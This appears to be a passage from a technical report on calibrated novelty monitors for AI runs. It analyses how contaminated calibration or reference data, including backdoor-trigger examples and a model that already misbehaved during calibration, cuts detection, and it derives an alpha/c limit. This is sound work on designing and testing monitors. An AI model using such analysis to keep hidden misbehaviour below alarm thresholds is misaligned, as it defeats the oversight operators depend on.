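High-scoring contamination in the calibration data reduces detection. Suppose all 50 harmful calibration runs score above all 949 benign ones. The threshold for a 1% target is the tenth largest score, which belongs to a harmful run. A new harmful run of the same kind triggers an alarm only if it ranks among the top ten of 51, which happens about 20% of the time. With clean calibration data, the monitor would have caught nearly all such runs.

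Bashari and colleagues measured this effect with a detector for unfamiliar images, using CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and six other image datasets as outliers. The table gives averages for a 1% target when outliers made up 5% of the calibration data.

| What the operator does with the calibration data | False-alarm rate | Detection, compared with doing nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4% | 1.00 |
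| Removes the highest-scoring 5% without checking | 3.6% | 4.16 |
| Checks the 50 highest-scoring and removes the outliers | 0.8% | 1.79 |
| Checks 50 random examples and keeps only the benign ones | 0.0% | 0.00 |
| Removes every outlier (not possible in practice) | 0.9% | 1.96 |

Removing high scores without checking them catches the most outliers, but only by breaking the false-alarm bound. Checking 50 random examples leaves too few calibration examples to raise any alarm at a 1% false-alarm target. Checking the 50 highest-scoring examples takes the same labour and gets most of the possible benefit. The theorem behind this method requires at least 4,999 calibration examples for 50 checks at a 1% target, and it allows the false-alarm rate to exceed the target by $1/(n_0+1)$.

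Contaminating the reference set gives harmful runs close neighbours. With $k = 10$, ten similar harmful runs in the reference set can make that kind of run look familiar, though nine may have little effect. The false-alarm bound still holds if the calibration runs are clean and the reference set is fixed beforehand. Functional attribution has a similar weakness. In one of Lyons Keenan and colleagues' image tests, its AUROC fell from 0.984 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted examples contained the same backdoor trigger as the test images. Examples with a different trigger made almost no difference.

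The worst case is a model that was already misbehaving when the operator collected the calibration runs. Suppose a share $c$ of those runs contained some hidden misbehaviour, and later runs contain the same mix. All the runs are then exchangeable, harmful ones included, so the rank proof limits the alarm rate over all of them to $\alpha$. Even if every alarm fell on a harmful run, the detection rate could be at most

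$$\frac{\alpha}{c}.$$

At a 1% target, the monitor flags on average at most 20% of the misbehaviour if the model misbehaved in one run in twenty, 2% if it misbehaved in half of the runs, and 1% if it misbehaved in all of them. This limit holds for any score, including functional attribution, and the operator sees the same low alarm rate as with a well-behaved model.

Checking outputs before trusting a run doesn't rule this out. Lyons Keenan and colleagues note that their method needs trusted examples in which both the answers and the internal mechanisms are sound, and a novelty monitor meant to catch hidden misbehaviour needs the same. Runs from an older, better-understood model can't simply replace these examples, for the same reason that a model update can invalidate a threshold.
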